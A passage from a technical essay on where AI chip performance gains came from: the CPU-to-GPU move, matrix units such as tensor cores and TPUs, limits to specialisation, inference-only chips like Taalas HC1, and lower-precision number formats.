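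The paper's timings suggest that the larger gain came more from the CPU losing efficiency on larger networks than from the GPU gaining it, although the paper attributes the gain to GPUs working more efficiently on large matrices. Between the smallest and largest networks, the CPU's time per weight more than tripled, while the GPU's fell by about 40%. If the CPU had stayed as efficient as it was on the smallest network, the 73-fold speed-up would have been about 22-fold.

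Even 22 probably overstates the gain from the hardware. Training these networks takes roughly ten FLOP per weight for each example, so on the largest network the CPU ran at only about 3.6 billion FLOP/s, against about 260 billion for the GPU. Lee and colleagues got 94 billion FLOP/s from four cores at nearly the same clock speed, so two cores should have reached roughly 47 billion. On that estimate, the GPU accounts for a factor of about 5.5 in the 73-fold speed-up, and the remaining factor of 13 came from a CPU program that ran far below the chip's capacity.

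Lee and colleagues at Intel found the same pattern in other fields. Published papers claimed that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times as fast as CPUs, but many compared carefully tuned GPU programs with untuned CPU programs, and some used a laptop CPU. One paper reported a 114-fold speed-up for a fluid simulation. When Lee's team used all the CPU's cores and its vector instructions and rearranged the data, the speed-up fell to fivefold.

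Intel's specifications show how easily a comparison can give GPUs a 100-fold advantage. A program that uses one core of the Core i7 and no vector instructions can do at most 6.4 billion FLOP/s. The GTX 280's peak is 146 times as high. Using all four cores and the vector instructions raises the CPU's maximum 16-fold, which reduces the GPU's advantage to a factor of nine.

Intel sold CPUs, so it stood to benefit from this result. According to TechSpot, Nvidia replied that the study used an outdated GPU, that it was unclear how well the GPU programs had been optimised, and that at least seven organisations had reported speed-ups of more than 100-fold. The first objection is fair, since bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* dates the GPU to June 2008 and the CPU to October 2009. But the study also favoured the GPU by leaving out the time taken to copy data to it, and customers' reports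 of 100-fold gains don't show how good their CPU programs were.

A comparison of two top chips from 2009 shows a larger advantage for GPUs. Slides on GPU architecture by David Black-Schaffer list an Intel CPU with a peak of 106 billion FLOP/s at 130 watts and an AMD graphics chip with a peak of 2,720 billion at 188 watts. The GPU's peak speed was 26 times the CPU's, or 18 times per watt. Black-Schaffer nevertheless considers Intel's study honest. A program limited by ordinary arithmetic couldn't have run 100 times as fast on that GPU as a fully tuned version on that CPU.

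For neural networks, the hardware gain at the time of the move was probably four- to tenfold, or somewhat more with the best GPUs. Researchers who had only the slower CPU programs did get the larger gains, but software can explain part of the jump in what they could train. An estimate of how much the chips improved should exclude that part.

### From 16,000 CPU cores to 12 GPUs

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a billion-weight network at Google on 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube videos. One of its artificial neurons came to respond to human faces and another to cats. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores.

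A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained a similar network in a couple of days on three machines with four gaming GPUs each. (Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, gives the equipment as two CPU cores and four GPUs, but the three machines had 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs between them.)

The ratio of more than 1,000 CPU cores to each GPU overstates how much faster a GPU was at arithmetic. If Google's cores were as fast as those of the Core i7, the cluster had a combined peak of about 400 trillion FLOP/s, while the 12 GPUs could do about 12 trillion with well-written code. Google's cluster therefore had about 30 times as much arithmetic capacity on paper, so arithmetic can't have been what limited it.

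Communication between machines is a more likely explanation. Google split each copy of the neural network across 169 machines and trained five copies at once. The copies exchanged updates through central servers. Coates and colleagues estimate that a GPU could calculate an update for 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, while sending those weights over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds. They connected their machines with InfiniBand, a much faster type of network, and used only three machines, which reduced the traffic.

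The researchers also changed the neural network to suit the hardware. Their first GPU program ran at 300 billion FLOP/s on chips capable of more than 1,000 billion. They then arranged the neurons in blocks that share the same inputs, which turned an irregular calculation into ordinary matrix multiplications. This raised the speed of the main operations to between 700 and 885 billion FLOP/s. Unlike Google, they trained the layers one after another. Because of these differences, the experiment is weak evidence about how GPUs compare with CPUs chip for chip, but it showed that a university laboratory could now work at Google's scale.

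AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had even more influence. It won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin after training for five to six days on two gaming GPUs. Its creators wrote that GPU memory and the training time they would tolerate limited the network's size, and that they could improve the results just by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Within a few years, nearly everyone in the field was training on GPUs.

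### Why the move came late

Neural networks had needed this kind of hardware for decades. Hooker points out that most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, and that researchers were calling for massively parallel machines in the early 1980s. Several groups built special computers for AI in the following years, but many suited other kinds of AI program, and none had enough buyers to pay for new generations of chips.

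CPUs were also improving so quickly that a specialised machine could be obsolete soon after it was finished. Waiting for the next CPU was cheaper and required no new software. That changed when Dennard scaling ended. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that growth in CPU speed on single tasks slowed around 2005, although total output on many parallel tasks kept growing at its earlier rate until about 2015.

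Demand from millions of video game players funded the development of cheap parallel chips, and in 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that let researchers use them for general calculations. Until then, few neural networks were large enough to justify the trouble of using these chips. Raina and colleagues list several networks from 2006 to 2008, none with more than 4 million weights.

### Why it can't happen again

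Nearly all large-scale AI training now runs on GPUs or similar chips such as Google's TPUs. CPUs still prepare data and coordinate the work, but they do very little of the arithmetic. For instance, an Nvidia server with eight H100 GPUs has only two CPUs. Moving the CPUs' remaining work to GPUs would save little, and much of that work involves branching, step-by-step tasks that CPUs handle better.

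The gain from moving to GPUs was largely complete before most of the growth that people now extrapolate. The estimates of 36% or 62% a year for AI chips compare GPUs and similar chips with one another, and Dally's 1,000-fold improvement starts from a GPU released in 2012, so none of these figures includes the gain over CPUs. Aschenbrenner is right to call the move a one-time gain, but those growth rates never depended on it, so there is no reason to expect them to fall now that it is over.

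The gap between the two kinds of chip has since widened, but only for some kinds of arithmetic. AMD's EPYC 9965, a server CPU announced in 2024, has 192 cores, each of which can do 64 FLOP per clock cycle in 32-bit arithmetic. At the chip's base clock of 2.25 GHz, that comes to about 28 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia announced the B200 GPU the same year, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that a GPU of that generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

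| | AMD EPYC 9965 (CPU) | Nvidia B200 (GPU) | GPU relative to CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, FLOP/s | 28 trillion | 62 trillion | 2.2 |
| Fastest 16-bit arithmetic, FLOP/s | at most 55 trillion | 2,200 trillion | at least 40 |
| Power | 500 W | 1,000 W | 2 |
| Price | $14,800 | $30,000–40,000 | 2.0–2.7 |

With 16-bit numbers, the B200 GPU does at least 20 times as much arithmetic per watt as the CPU and at least 15 times as much per dollar, but it has almost no advantage on either measure with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Most of the present gap in arithmetic therefore comes from matrix units and shorter numbers, neither of which is unique to GPUs. Intel has built matrix units into its server CPUs since 2023. The 32-bit comparison understates what a GPU could do, because Nvidia used much of the B200's silicon for matrix units, and it leaves out the GPU's much faster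 memory.

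## What did units for matrix multiplication add, and how much specialisation is left?

Matrix units made Nvidia's chips about four times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic in 2017 and removed most of the overhead of handling instructions. By Dally's energy figures, removing the rest would save only about a sixth to a fifth of the energy in a matrix instruction. Chips that only run finished models can still gain much more, mainly by not fetching weights from external memory, but the fastest of them can't train models.

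### How a tensor core works

The basic step in matrix multiplication is the multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A tensor core, Nvidia's version of a matrix unit, does many of these steps at once. It calculates

D = A × B + C

where each letter stands for a 4 × 4 matrix. D contains 16 numbers, and each is the sum of four products and one number from C. That takes 64 multiply-adds, and the 2017 version did all of them in one clock cycle, according to Nvidia. The numbers in A and B have 16 bits, but those in C and D can have 32, which limits rounding errors in long sums.

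The tensor core also reads fewer numbers. Sixty-four separate multiply-adds would each read two factors and a running total, or 192 numbers altogether, while the matrix instruction reads the 48 numbers in A, B and C once.

The V100 had 640 tensor cores and a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Nvidia advertised this as 12 times the 32-bit speed of the previous chip, the P100, but only a factor of four came from the tensor cores. Another factor of 1.5 came from faster ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which rose from 10.6 trillion FLOP/s on the P100, according to Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, to 15.7 trillion on the V100, by Nvidia's figures. The remaining factor of 2 came from using 16-bit numbers, which ordinary units on both chips handle twice as fast as 32-bit ones. Early test programs reached 83 trillion FLOP/s on the tensor cores, about three times the speed of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic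 on the same chip.

### Google's grid of multipliers

Google had a chip for matrix multiplication in its datacenters two years before the V100. In 2013 its engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its datacenters. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip that Google designed and deployed within 15 months to avoid this. The chip only ran trained models, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

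The first TPU has a grid of 256 × 256 cells, each of which can multiply two 8-bit integers and add the result to a sum. A multiplication proceeds as follows:

1. The chip loads one weight into each cell, where it stays while a whole batch of inputs passes through.
2. Input numbers enter from the left and move one cell to the right in each clock cycle.
3. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down.
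4. A finished sum leaves the bottom of each column. Each row starts one cycle after the row above it, so the calculation crosses the grid as a diagonal wave.

Engineers call this a systolic array because data moves through it in regular pulses, like blood pumped by the heart. The chip reads each input from its main on-chip memory once and uses it 256 times, so 256 reads are enough for 65,536 multiply-adds. This saves energy because reading a large memory takes much more energy than arithmetic.

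The TPU also needs very few instructions, because one instruction can send a batch of inputs through the grid. A batch of 200 inputs takes about 13 million multiply-adds. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

### The first TPU against CPUs and GPUs

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same datacenters. The test programs represented 95% of Google's work with trained neural networks at the time.

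| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU (one of two dies) | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, trillion operations per second | 2.6 (8-bit) | 2.8 (floating-point) | 92 (8-bit) |
| Measured power when busy | 145 W | 98 W | 40 W |
| Data from external memory per second | 51 GB | 160 GB | 34 GB |

On average, the TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. Memory limited its speed on four of the six programs. With the K80's faster memory, it would have been an estimated 30 to 50 times as fast.

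These results combine the gains from specialisation and lower precision. The TPU runs at a quarter of its speed when both inputs have 16 bits, which would reduce its peak to 23 trillion operations a second, or 8 times the K80's peak instead of 33 times. The test also suited the TPU because users were waiting for answers, so Google limited response times. Those limits ruled out the large batches that the K80 needs to be efficient, and the K80 was barely faster than the CPU as a result.

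The gap shrank once GPUs had matrix units. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's fourth-generation TPU with Nvidia's A100 in systems of similar size. The TPU was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast and used 1.3 to 1.9 times less power. Google ran this comparison too, so it is unlikely to understate the TPU's lead.

Dally expects this to continue. In his 2022 slides, he describes the GPU as a platform for specialised hardware and predicts that whatever works in other accelerators will end up in GPUs.

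### How much overhead is left

Dally estimates that a GPU spends 30 picojoules on handling an instruction. This overhead stays about the same however much arithmetic the instruction does, so it is a smaller share of the energy used by instructions that do more arithmetic.

| Instruction | Arithmetic, picojoules | Overhead, picojoules | Overhead as share of total | Gain in work per joule if overhead fell to zero |
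|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 95% | 21-fold |
| Four 16-bit multiplications, added up | 6 | 30 | 83% | 6-fold |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 | 30 | 21% | 1.27-fold |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 160 | 30 | 16% | 1.19-fold |

Dally's slide gives the overhead as 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. These figures exaggerate the improvement because the first two are percentages of the arithmetic alone, while the last two are percentages of the total. As percentages of the arithmetic, the last two would be 27% and 19%.

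A chip with no instruction overhead would therefore do at most 1.19 to 1.27 times as much matrix arithmetic with the same energy. No real chip could reach that limit, because the 30 picojoules include the energy used to read the inputs, and every design has to read them. Matrix units had removed most of the waste by 2018, when Nvidia added the 8-bit version.

This limit applies only to instruction overhead. In Google's test, the TPU v4 was faster than the A100 and drew less power, so the A100 used 1.6 to 3.2 times as much energy for the same job. Removing instruction overhead could not save that much. GPUs also use power and chip area for caches, large register files and 64-bit arithmetic, which a TPU can omit or shrink. A GPU maker could still get some of this gain, perhaps a factor of two, but Google's chips already have it.

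Memory also limits the gains from specialisation. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) notes that memory usually accounts for most of a specialised chip's area and power. More efficient arithmetic does little to reduce the area and power that memory uses.

### Skipping zeros

Multiplying by zero is wasted work, and many weights in a trained network are small enough to set to zero with little harm. But zeros in random places make the work irregular. In his 2022 slides, Dally calls saving energy through such sparsity "surprisingly difficult", because the overhead of irregularity easily outweighs the saved arithmetic. Two research chips for sparse networks, EIE and SCNN, brought only marginal gains for the whole system.

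Nvidia introduced 2:4 sparsity with the A100 in 2020. In this fixed pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. A developer typically removes the two smallest weights in each group, then trains the network a little longer to recover accuracy. The chip stores the other two weights with their positions, picks out the inputs that match them, and skips the rest. This halves the number of multiplications and doubles the A100's 16-bit peak from 312 to 624 trillion FLOP/s. Storage falls by less than half, from 64 bits for four 16-bit weights to 36 bits for two weights and their positions.

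Real programs get less than this doubling, and most large language models still use dense weights. Sparsity suits training particularly poorly because the weights change after every batch, and so does the best pair to keep in each group. Training also multiplies by the transpose of the weight matrix, where the groups of four run in the other direction and may not fit the pattern.

Google's engineers left sparsity out of the first TPU to save time and wrote that it would have high priority in later designs. Nine years later, their account of how the matrix unit developed mentions larger grids and 8-bit arithmetic but no circuit for skipping zeros. (Recent TPUs do have "SparseCores", but these mainly look up entries in large tables.)

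Dally thinks networks could keep only 25% or even 10% of their weights, for a theoretical gain of fourfold or tenfold. Large models might not stay accurate enough with so few weights, and even the twofold version, which keeps half of them, is not yet routine.

### The accelerator wall

*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) argues that chip specialisation in general has diminishing returns, because there are only so many ways to map a calculation onto a fixed number of transistors. Designers find the best ones fairly soon, and after that a specialised chip improves only as fast as its transistors do.

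To test this, they split each improvement into two factors:

total gain = gain from better transistors × gain from better design

A model based on data from 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs predicts how fast a chip should be from its transistor count, manufacturing process, clock speed and power. The design gain is whatever this prediction does not explain.

| Application | Total gain | Design gain | Further gain they projected |
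|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, dedicated chips | 510 | 1.7 | 2 to 20 |
| Video decoding, dedicated chips | 64 | less than 1 | 3 to 130 |
| Game graphics, GPUs | up to 16 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| Image recognition, reconfigurable chips | 9 to 24 | up to 6 | 2.1 to 3.4 |

Bitcoin mining shows the pattern most clearly. The best dedicated chips did about 600,000 times as much work per square millimetre as an early CPU. The first dedicated chip accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and the rest came almost entirely from better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that "optimization gains are non-recurring."

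Neural networks were the exception in the researchers' data. Design gains were still large because the field was young, and the researchers expected them to level off as it matured. They also assumed in their projections that 5 nm would be the last manufacturing process. This proved wrong, so the projected totals are too low, but the error doesn't affect their finding about past design gains.

A harder problem is that the method counts every improvement from adding arithmetic units as a gain from transistors, even though arranging billions of extra transistors so that they all do useful work also takes good design. Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's gains has the opposite problem, because it attributes very little to manufacturing.

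The GPU data in *The Accelerator Wall* end just before tensor cores arrived. The V100 then brought a fourfold gain that better transistors don't explain, which shows that a mature kind of chip can still improve sharply when its main task changes from graphics to matrix multiplication.

Since that jump, most of the growth in the speed of Nvidia's matrix units has come from more transistors, much as Fuchs and Wentzlaff would predict. The B300 has 208 billion transistors, about ten times the V100's 21 billion, and does 16-bit matrix arithmetic 20 times as fast. Speed per transistor therefore only doubled in the eight years between the two chips, which is 9% a year, and part of that came from higher clock speeds. Matrix-unit speed has grown 44% a year since 2017, and an end to gains from specialisation would slow that growth only a little.

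### Two replies to the wall

Google's engineers say that TPUs have "hurdled the Accelerator Wall". Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that the peak speed of a full TPU supercomputer rose 3,600-fold between 2017 and 2025. Connecting more chips accounts for a factor of 36, and faster chips account for the remaining factor of 100. The gain per chip falls to a factor of 50 if the 2017 and 2025 chips both use 16-bit numbers.

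The remaining 50-fold gain doesn't contradict Fuchs and Wentzlaff either. According to the Google paper, TPUs changed mainly in the size and number of their components, with few new features. Ironwood, the 2025 chip, has larger grids of multipliers and two dies per package. *The Accelerator Wall* would count nearly all of this as a gain from transistors.

Energy efficiency is better evidence for Google's side. Performance per watt rose about 30-fold, or 15-fold (40% a year) with 16-bit numbers. Newer transistors must account for part of this gain, but the paper doesn't separate out their share.

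*Communications of the ACM* has published a different reply. *Defying Moore* argues that good design matters more for AI chips than the newest transistors. Its model starts from a program that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% on moving data from memory and 10% on other delays. Going from a 12 nm to a 3 nm process makes the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and shortens the other delays by a factor of about 2.6, but leaves memory unchanged. The whole program then runs

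1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9 times as fast.

The article also describes a design called Galileo, which beats the A100 and the H100 in the article's modelling although it uses the older 12 nm process. Galileo omits 64-bit arithmetic and large register files, and it sends data to its processors before they request it. If a real chip matched these results, it would show that GPUs still leave a good deal of performance unused. The 2.9 is somewhat low as a forecast because memory has also become faster, with a tenfold increase in speed over eight years in Google's chips.

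### Chips for inference only

Running a trained model, known as inference, leaves more room for specialisation than training does. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights from memory. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes in 16-bit form. Ironwood can read 7,300 gigabytes a second from its memory, so for a single user it could produce at most about 460 tokens a second, using less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

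Groq and Cerebras sell chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory, which makes reading them much faster. The startup Taalas went further in February 2026 with the HC1, which has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* (2026) compares the three companies' chips on this model.

| Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Models it can run | Can it train? |
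|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | about 600 | Many | No |
| Cerebras | about 2,000 | Many | Yes |
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | One | No |

CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) adds that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras chip and uses a tenth of the power. Part of the gain comes from lower precision, since the HC1 stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits (Willison, 2026). heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes the chip as a technology demonstrator.

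The HC1 is fast because it never has to fetch a weight, so its speed is a poor guide to how fast arithmetic can get. Each token takes about 16 billion operations, so 17,000 tokens a second is 272 trillion operations a second, roughly a quarter of an H100's theoretical peak with 16-bit numbers. A GPU can use each weight it fetches to serve many users at once, which makes its total output far higher than its speed for one user.

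Buyers of an HC1 give up nearly all flexibility. They can change how much text the model takes into account and load small add-on matrices that adjust its behaviour, but they need a new chip to run a new model. Llama 3.1 8B, the model built into the HC1, was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip. The HC1 can't be used for training, because training changes the weights and the chip's are fixed in hardware.

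Google is taking a milder step in the same direction. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the eighth generation of TPUs will have separate chips for training and inference.

### Computing in memory, with analog circuits or with light

Some designs avoid moving weights by doing the calculation in the memory that stores them. In an analog version, each weight is stored as a component's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. The input is applied as a voltage, and the resulting current equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents that meet in one wire add up automatically. Optical chips do something similar by changing the brightness or phase of light.

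Both approaches lose precision to noise, and converting signals between analog and digital form uses up much of the energy they save. These problems are worse in training because it adjusts weights in very small steps and rewrites them constantly. An analog memory with fixed weights is better suited to inference.

Dally dismissed analog and optical designs as "Not Competitive" in his 2022 slides. That judgement is more than four years old, and he is the chief scientist of a company that sells digital chips. Sales give it some support, though, since all 24 chips in Epoch AI's price analysis, which runs to the end of 2025, are digital GPUs or similar accelerators. The analysis leaves out several smaller makers.

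### What flexibility is worth

A designer who fits a chip closely to one kind of model risks being left with hardware that nobody needs. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, works out how much better a specialised circuit has to be to justify this risk. Suppose a share S of the work keeps changing, so that only programmable circuits can do it, and a specialised circuit does the rest R times as efficiently. Specialisation pays only if

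R > 1 / (1 − S).

If 90% of the work keeps changing, the specialised circuit has to be more than ten times as efficient as the programmable circuits it replaces. Moving 1% of the chip from programmable to specialised circuits slows that 90% by about 1%, so the remaining 10% has to speed up by at least 9% to compensate. At 95%, the threshold is 20 times. Nobody has measured S for AI, so the formula explains why designers limit specialisation but can't be used to calculate exactly how much they should specialise.

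Lu does not count the TPU's matrix unit as narrow specialisation, because almost any neural network can use it. In Google's records, recurrent networks, an older design, fell from 29% of the work on TPUs in 2016 to below 0.5% by 2026, when Transformers had reached 74%. A chip built around recurrent networks would have been useless within a few years, but Google has kept the basic design of its training chips, which it settled before the Transformer existed.

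This history weakens one of Aschenbrenner's examples of a one-time gain, the adaptation of chips to Transformers, because Google's chips needed no new basic design for Transformers. The H100's Transformer Engine mainly manages 8-bit arithmetic, so its benefit belongs with the gains from shorter numbers.

### Cheaper chips or lower margins?

In Epoch AI's data, custom chips look much cheaper than Nvidia's per unit of peak performance. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought 5.9 times as much peak performance with Google's TPU v6e as with Nvidia's H100. The ratio was 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300.

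Epoch AI explains that the prices behind these figures are not comparable. For Nvidia, it uses the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. For Google and Amazon, which mostly use their own chips or rent them out, it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners.

The TPU v6e has 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, but Nvidia's margin could account for the whole difference. The two would be equal if making a GB300 cost 40% of its sale price, a gross margin of 60%, and Nvidia's company-wide gross margin has recently been above 70%. The GB300's score probably benefits from its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. Without that advantage, the TPU would have about 3.8 times the performance per dollar, and the two would be equal at a margin of 74%, still close to Nvidia's.

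Energy use gives a comparison that doesn't depend on prices. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the power of Google's Ironwood at roughly 600 watts, which works out at 3.8 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per watt, compared with 2.2 trillion for Nvidia's B200. The gap may be smaller, because Google's table implies that power per chip has risen 3.4-fold since the TPU v2, which was rated at 280 watts. Ironwood would then use about 950 watts, and its lead would be only 10%.

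Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to other companies. If competition cuts Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50%, its customers will get twice as much computing for their money. Like the gain from matrix units, this could happen only once.

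## Why do numbers with fewer bits make chips faster?

Halving the number of bits in a number makes the multiplier circuit about a quarter as large, but only halves the storage and wiring. Each halving doubles peak speed on most chips. AI has already gone from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit.

### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point format is scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, several bits give an exponent, and the remaining bits give a fraction:

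value = ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − bias)

The chip doesn't store the 1, because it is the same for every number. The bias is a fixed offset that makes negative powers possible. (A slightly different rule applies when the stored exponent is 0, so that the format can reach zero.)

The number 5.3, for example, is 1.325 × 2². One of the 8-bit formats has three fraction bits, so its fractions are multiples of 1/8. The chip rounds 1.325 to the nearest available value, 1.375, and so stores 5.3 as 1.375 × 4 = 5.5. This format adds a bias of 7 to the exponent, so 2 becomes 9, or 1001 in binary. The eight bits are 0 for the plus sign, 1001 for the exponent and 011 for the fraction 3/8.

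| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Largest rounding error | 5.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 2 × 10^308 | 2 × 10^−308 | 1 part in 9 × 10^15 | 5.2999999999999998 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3 × 10^38 | 1 × 10^−38 | 1 in 17 million | 5.3000002 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3 × 10^38 | 1 × 10^−38 | 1 in 2,049 | 5.3008 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00006 | 1 in 2,049 | 5.3008 |
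| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3 × 10^38 | 1 × 10^−38 | 1 in 257 | 5.3125 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 1 in 17 | 5.5 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.00006 | 1 in 9 | 5 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 in 5 | 6 |

Exponent bits determine how large and small the numbers can get, and fraction bits determine how finely spaced they are. BF16, which Google introduced, has the range of FP32 but less precision than FP16. The two 8-bit formats also differ in their balance of range and precision. According to *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024), the weights and the values passing forward through a neural network need more precision, while the gradients (the corrections passed backwards in training) need more range.

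### Multipliers shrink with the square of the length

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip compares the signs, adds the exponents and multiplies the two "1 + fraction" parts. Only the last step takes much silicon. It works like long multiplication on paper, where you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other. A format with three fraction bits has four significant bits, counting the 1 that the chip doesn't store, so the circuit must compute and add 4 × 4 = 16 one-bit products.

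| Format | Significant bits | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 53 | 2,809 |
| FP32 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 and TF32 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 |
| FP4 | 2 | 4 |

The rule matches real circuits well. In Dally's figures for a 45 nm process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and a 16-bit one takes up 1,640, a ratio of 4.7, close to the predicted 576/121, or 4.8. The rule is less exact for integers. A 32-bit integer multiplier should be 16 times the size of an 8-bit one but is 12 times the size, although it uses about 16 times the energy.

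To multiply two numbers, a chip multiplies their fractions but only adds their exponents, so the exponent needs much less circuitry than the fraction. BF16 and FP16 are both 16 bits long, but BF16 has a 7-bit fraction and FP16 has a 10-bit one. If a multiplier's area grows with the square of the fraction's length, a BF16 multiplier takes up about half the area of an FP16 one.

### Why speed usually doubles instead of quadrupling

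A chip also has to store the numbers and carry them to the multipliers. Wires that deliver sixteen 16-bit numbers per clock cycle can deliver thirty-two 8-bit numbers. If a designer used the space saved by smaller multipliers to fit four times as many, the same wires could supply only half of them.

Adding up the products is a further cost, and one that shrinks little. Floating-point addition is surprisingly expensive, because the circuit has to shift one number until the exponents match, add, and then shift the result back into standard form. To limit rounding errors, matrix units usually keep the running total in a longer format than the inputs. Dally's figures show the effect on a single multiply-add:

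| Multiplier | Adder | Total area, square micrometres | Energy, picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 11,884 | 4.6 |
| 16-bit | 32-bit | 5,824 | 2.0 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 3,000 | 1.5 |

Going from 32 bits to 16 throughout shrinks the unit to a quarter of its size, but if the running total stays at 32 bits, as on tensor cores, the unit shrinks only to half, which matches the usual doubling of speed. The factor of 4 for each halving of the bits in Dally's breakdown is therefore about right for a multiplier on its own but too high for a matrix unit.

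The adders matter even more with shorter inputs. In *MIAO*, Wong, Rakela and colleagues (2026) designed grids of multipliers for inputs of 8, 6 and 4 bits. The circuits that add up the products took up more than half of the area in their baseline designs, and about 65% in one breakdown, although the running totals had only 16 bits.

In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) modelled matrix units of equal speed for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers. The 4-bit unit needed 54% of the area and 55% of the energy of the 8-bit unit. It would have needed 25% by the multiplier rule alone. They made 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit in their model of a chip that handles both formats, to match the rate at which data can arrive.

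Doubling the speed each time the number of bits is halved is a design choice, and Nvidia's newer chips depart from it. On the B200, each step from 16 to 8 to 4 bits doubles the speed, from 2,250 to 4,500 to 9,000 trillion FLOP/s. On the B300, the step from 8 to 4 bits triples it. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Nvidia lists 4,000 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17,500 with 8-bit and 35,000 with 4-bit, so the first step multiplies speed by 4.4. Rubin is therefore 3.9 times as fast as the B200 with 8-bit numbers but only 1.8 times as fast with 16-bit ones. The quadratic saving on multipliers makes such jumps possible if designers add more wiring and memory.

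A chip does arithmetic faster in a shorter number format only if it has circuits for that format. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) tested the GPU in Apple's M5 chip, which accepts 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers. Calculations with 8-bit floating-point numbers ran no faster than those with 16-bit numbers, and calculations with 4-bit ones ran 15% to 22% slower. Only calculations with 8-bit integers, which the hardware handles directly, were nearly twice as fast.

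### The gain for AI started at 32 bits

Neural networks mostly trained in FP32, while FP64 was the norm in supercomputing, for simulations of systems such as weather and fluid flow. Aschenbrenner mixes up these two fields in the shorter version of his argument, where he describes the gain as a move from 64-bit to 8-bit numbers.

AI researchers had a strong reason to avoid 64-bit numbers, because the available chips processed them much more slowly than 32-bit ones. Nvidia's K10 of 2012 used the same GPU as its gaming cards. According to The Next Platform, a news site on high-end computing, the K10 could do 4.58 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and only 0.19 trillion with 64-bit ones, a ratio of 24 to 1. On the K20X, which Nvidia designed partly for science, the ratio was 3 to 1, and according to the site, some early AI programs used 64-bit numbers on that chip.

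Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 8, which is two halvings, makes it 4 times faster. The popular phrase starts from 64 bits, which would mean three halvings and a factor of 8, so it overstates AI's gain about twofold. AI completed its third halving only with the 4-bit arithmetic of the Blackwell generation. Aschenbrenner's original wording, which mentions both 64-bit and 32-bit numbers, is closer to what happened.

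### What happened to 64-bit arithmetic

By the multiplier rule, one FP64 multiplier takes as much silicon as 23 FP16 multipliers or 176 FP8 ones. Nvidia kept improving 64-bit speed until 2022, though far more slowly than AI arithmetic. The Next Platform calculates a 23-fold gain in 64-bit speed from the K20X to the H100 on ordinary units and 46-fold with tensor cores, while AI programs that moved from FP32 to sparse FP8 gained about 1,000-fold in theory. Nvidia has reduced 64-bit speed since then.

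| Chip | Year | Fastest built-in 64-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP/s | 16-bit matrix speed as a multiple of 64-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
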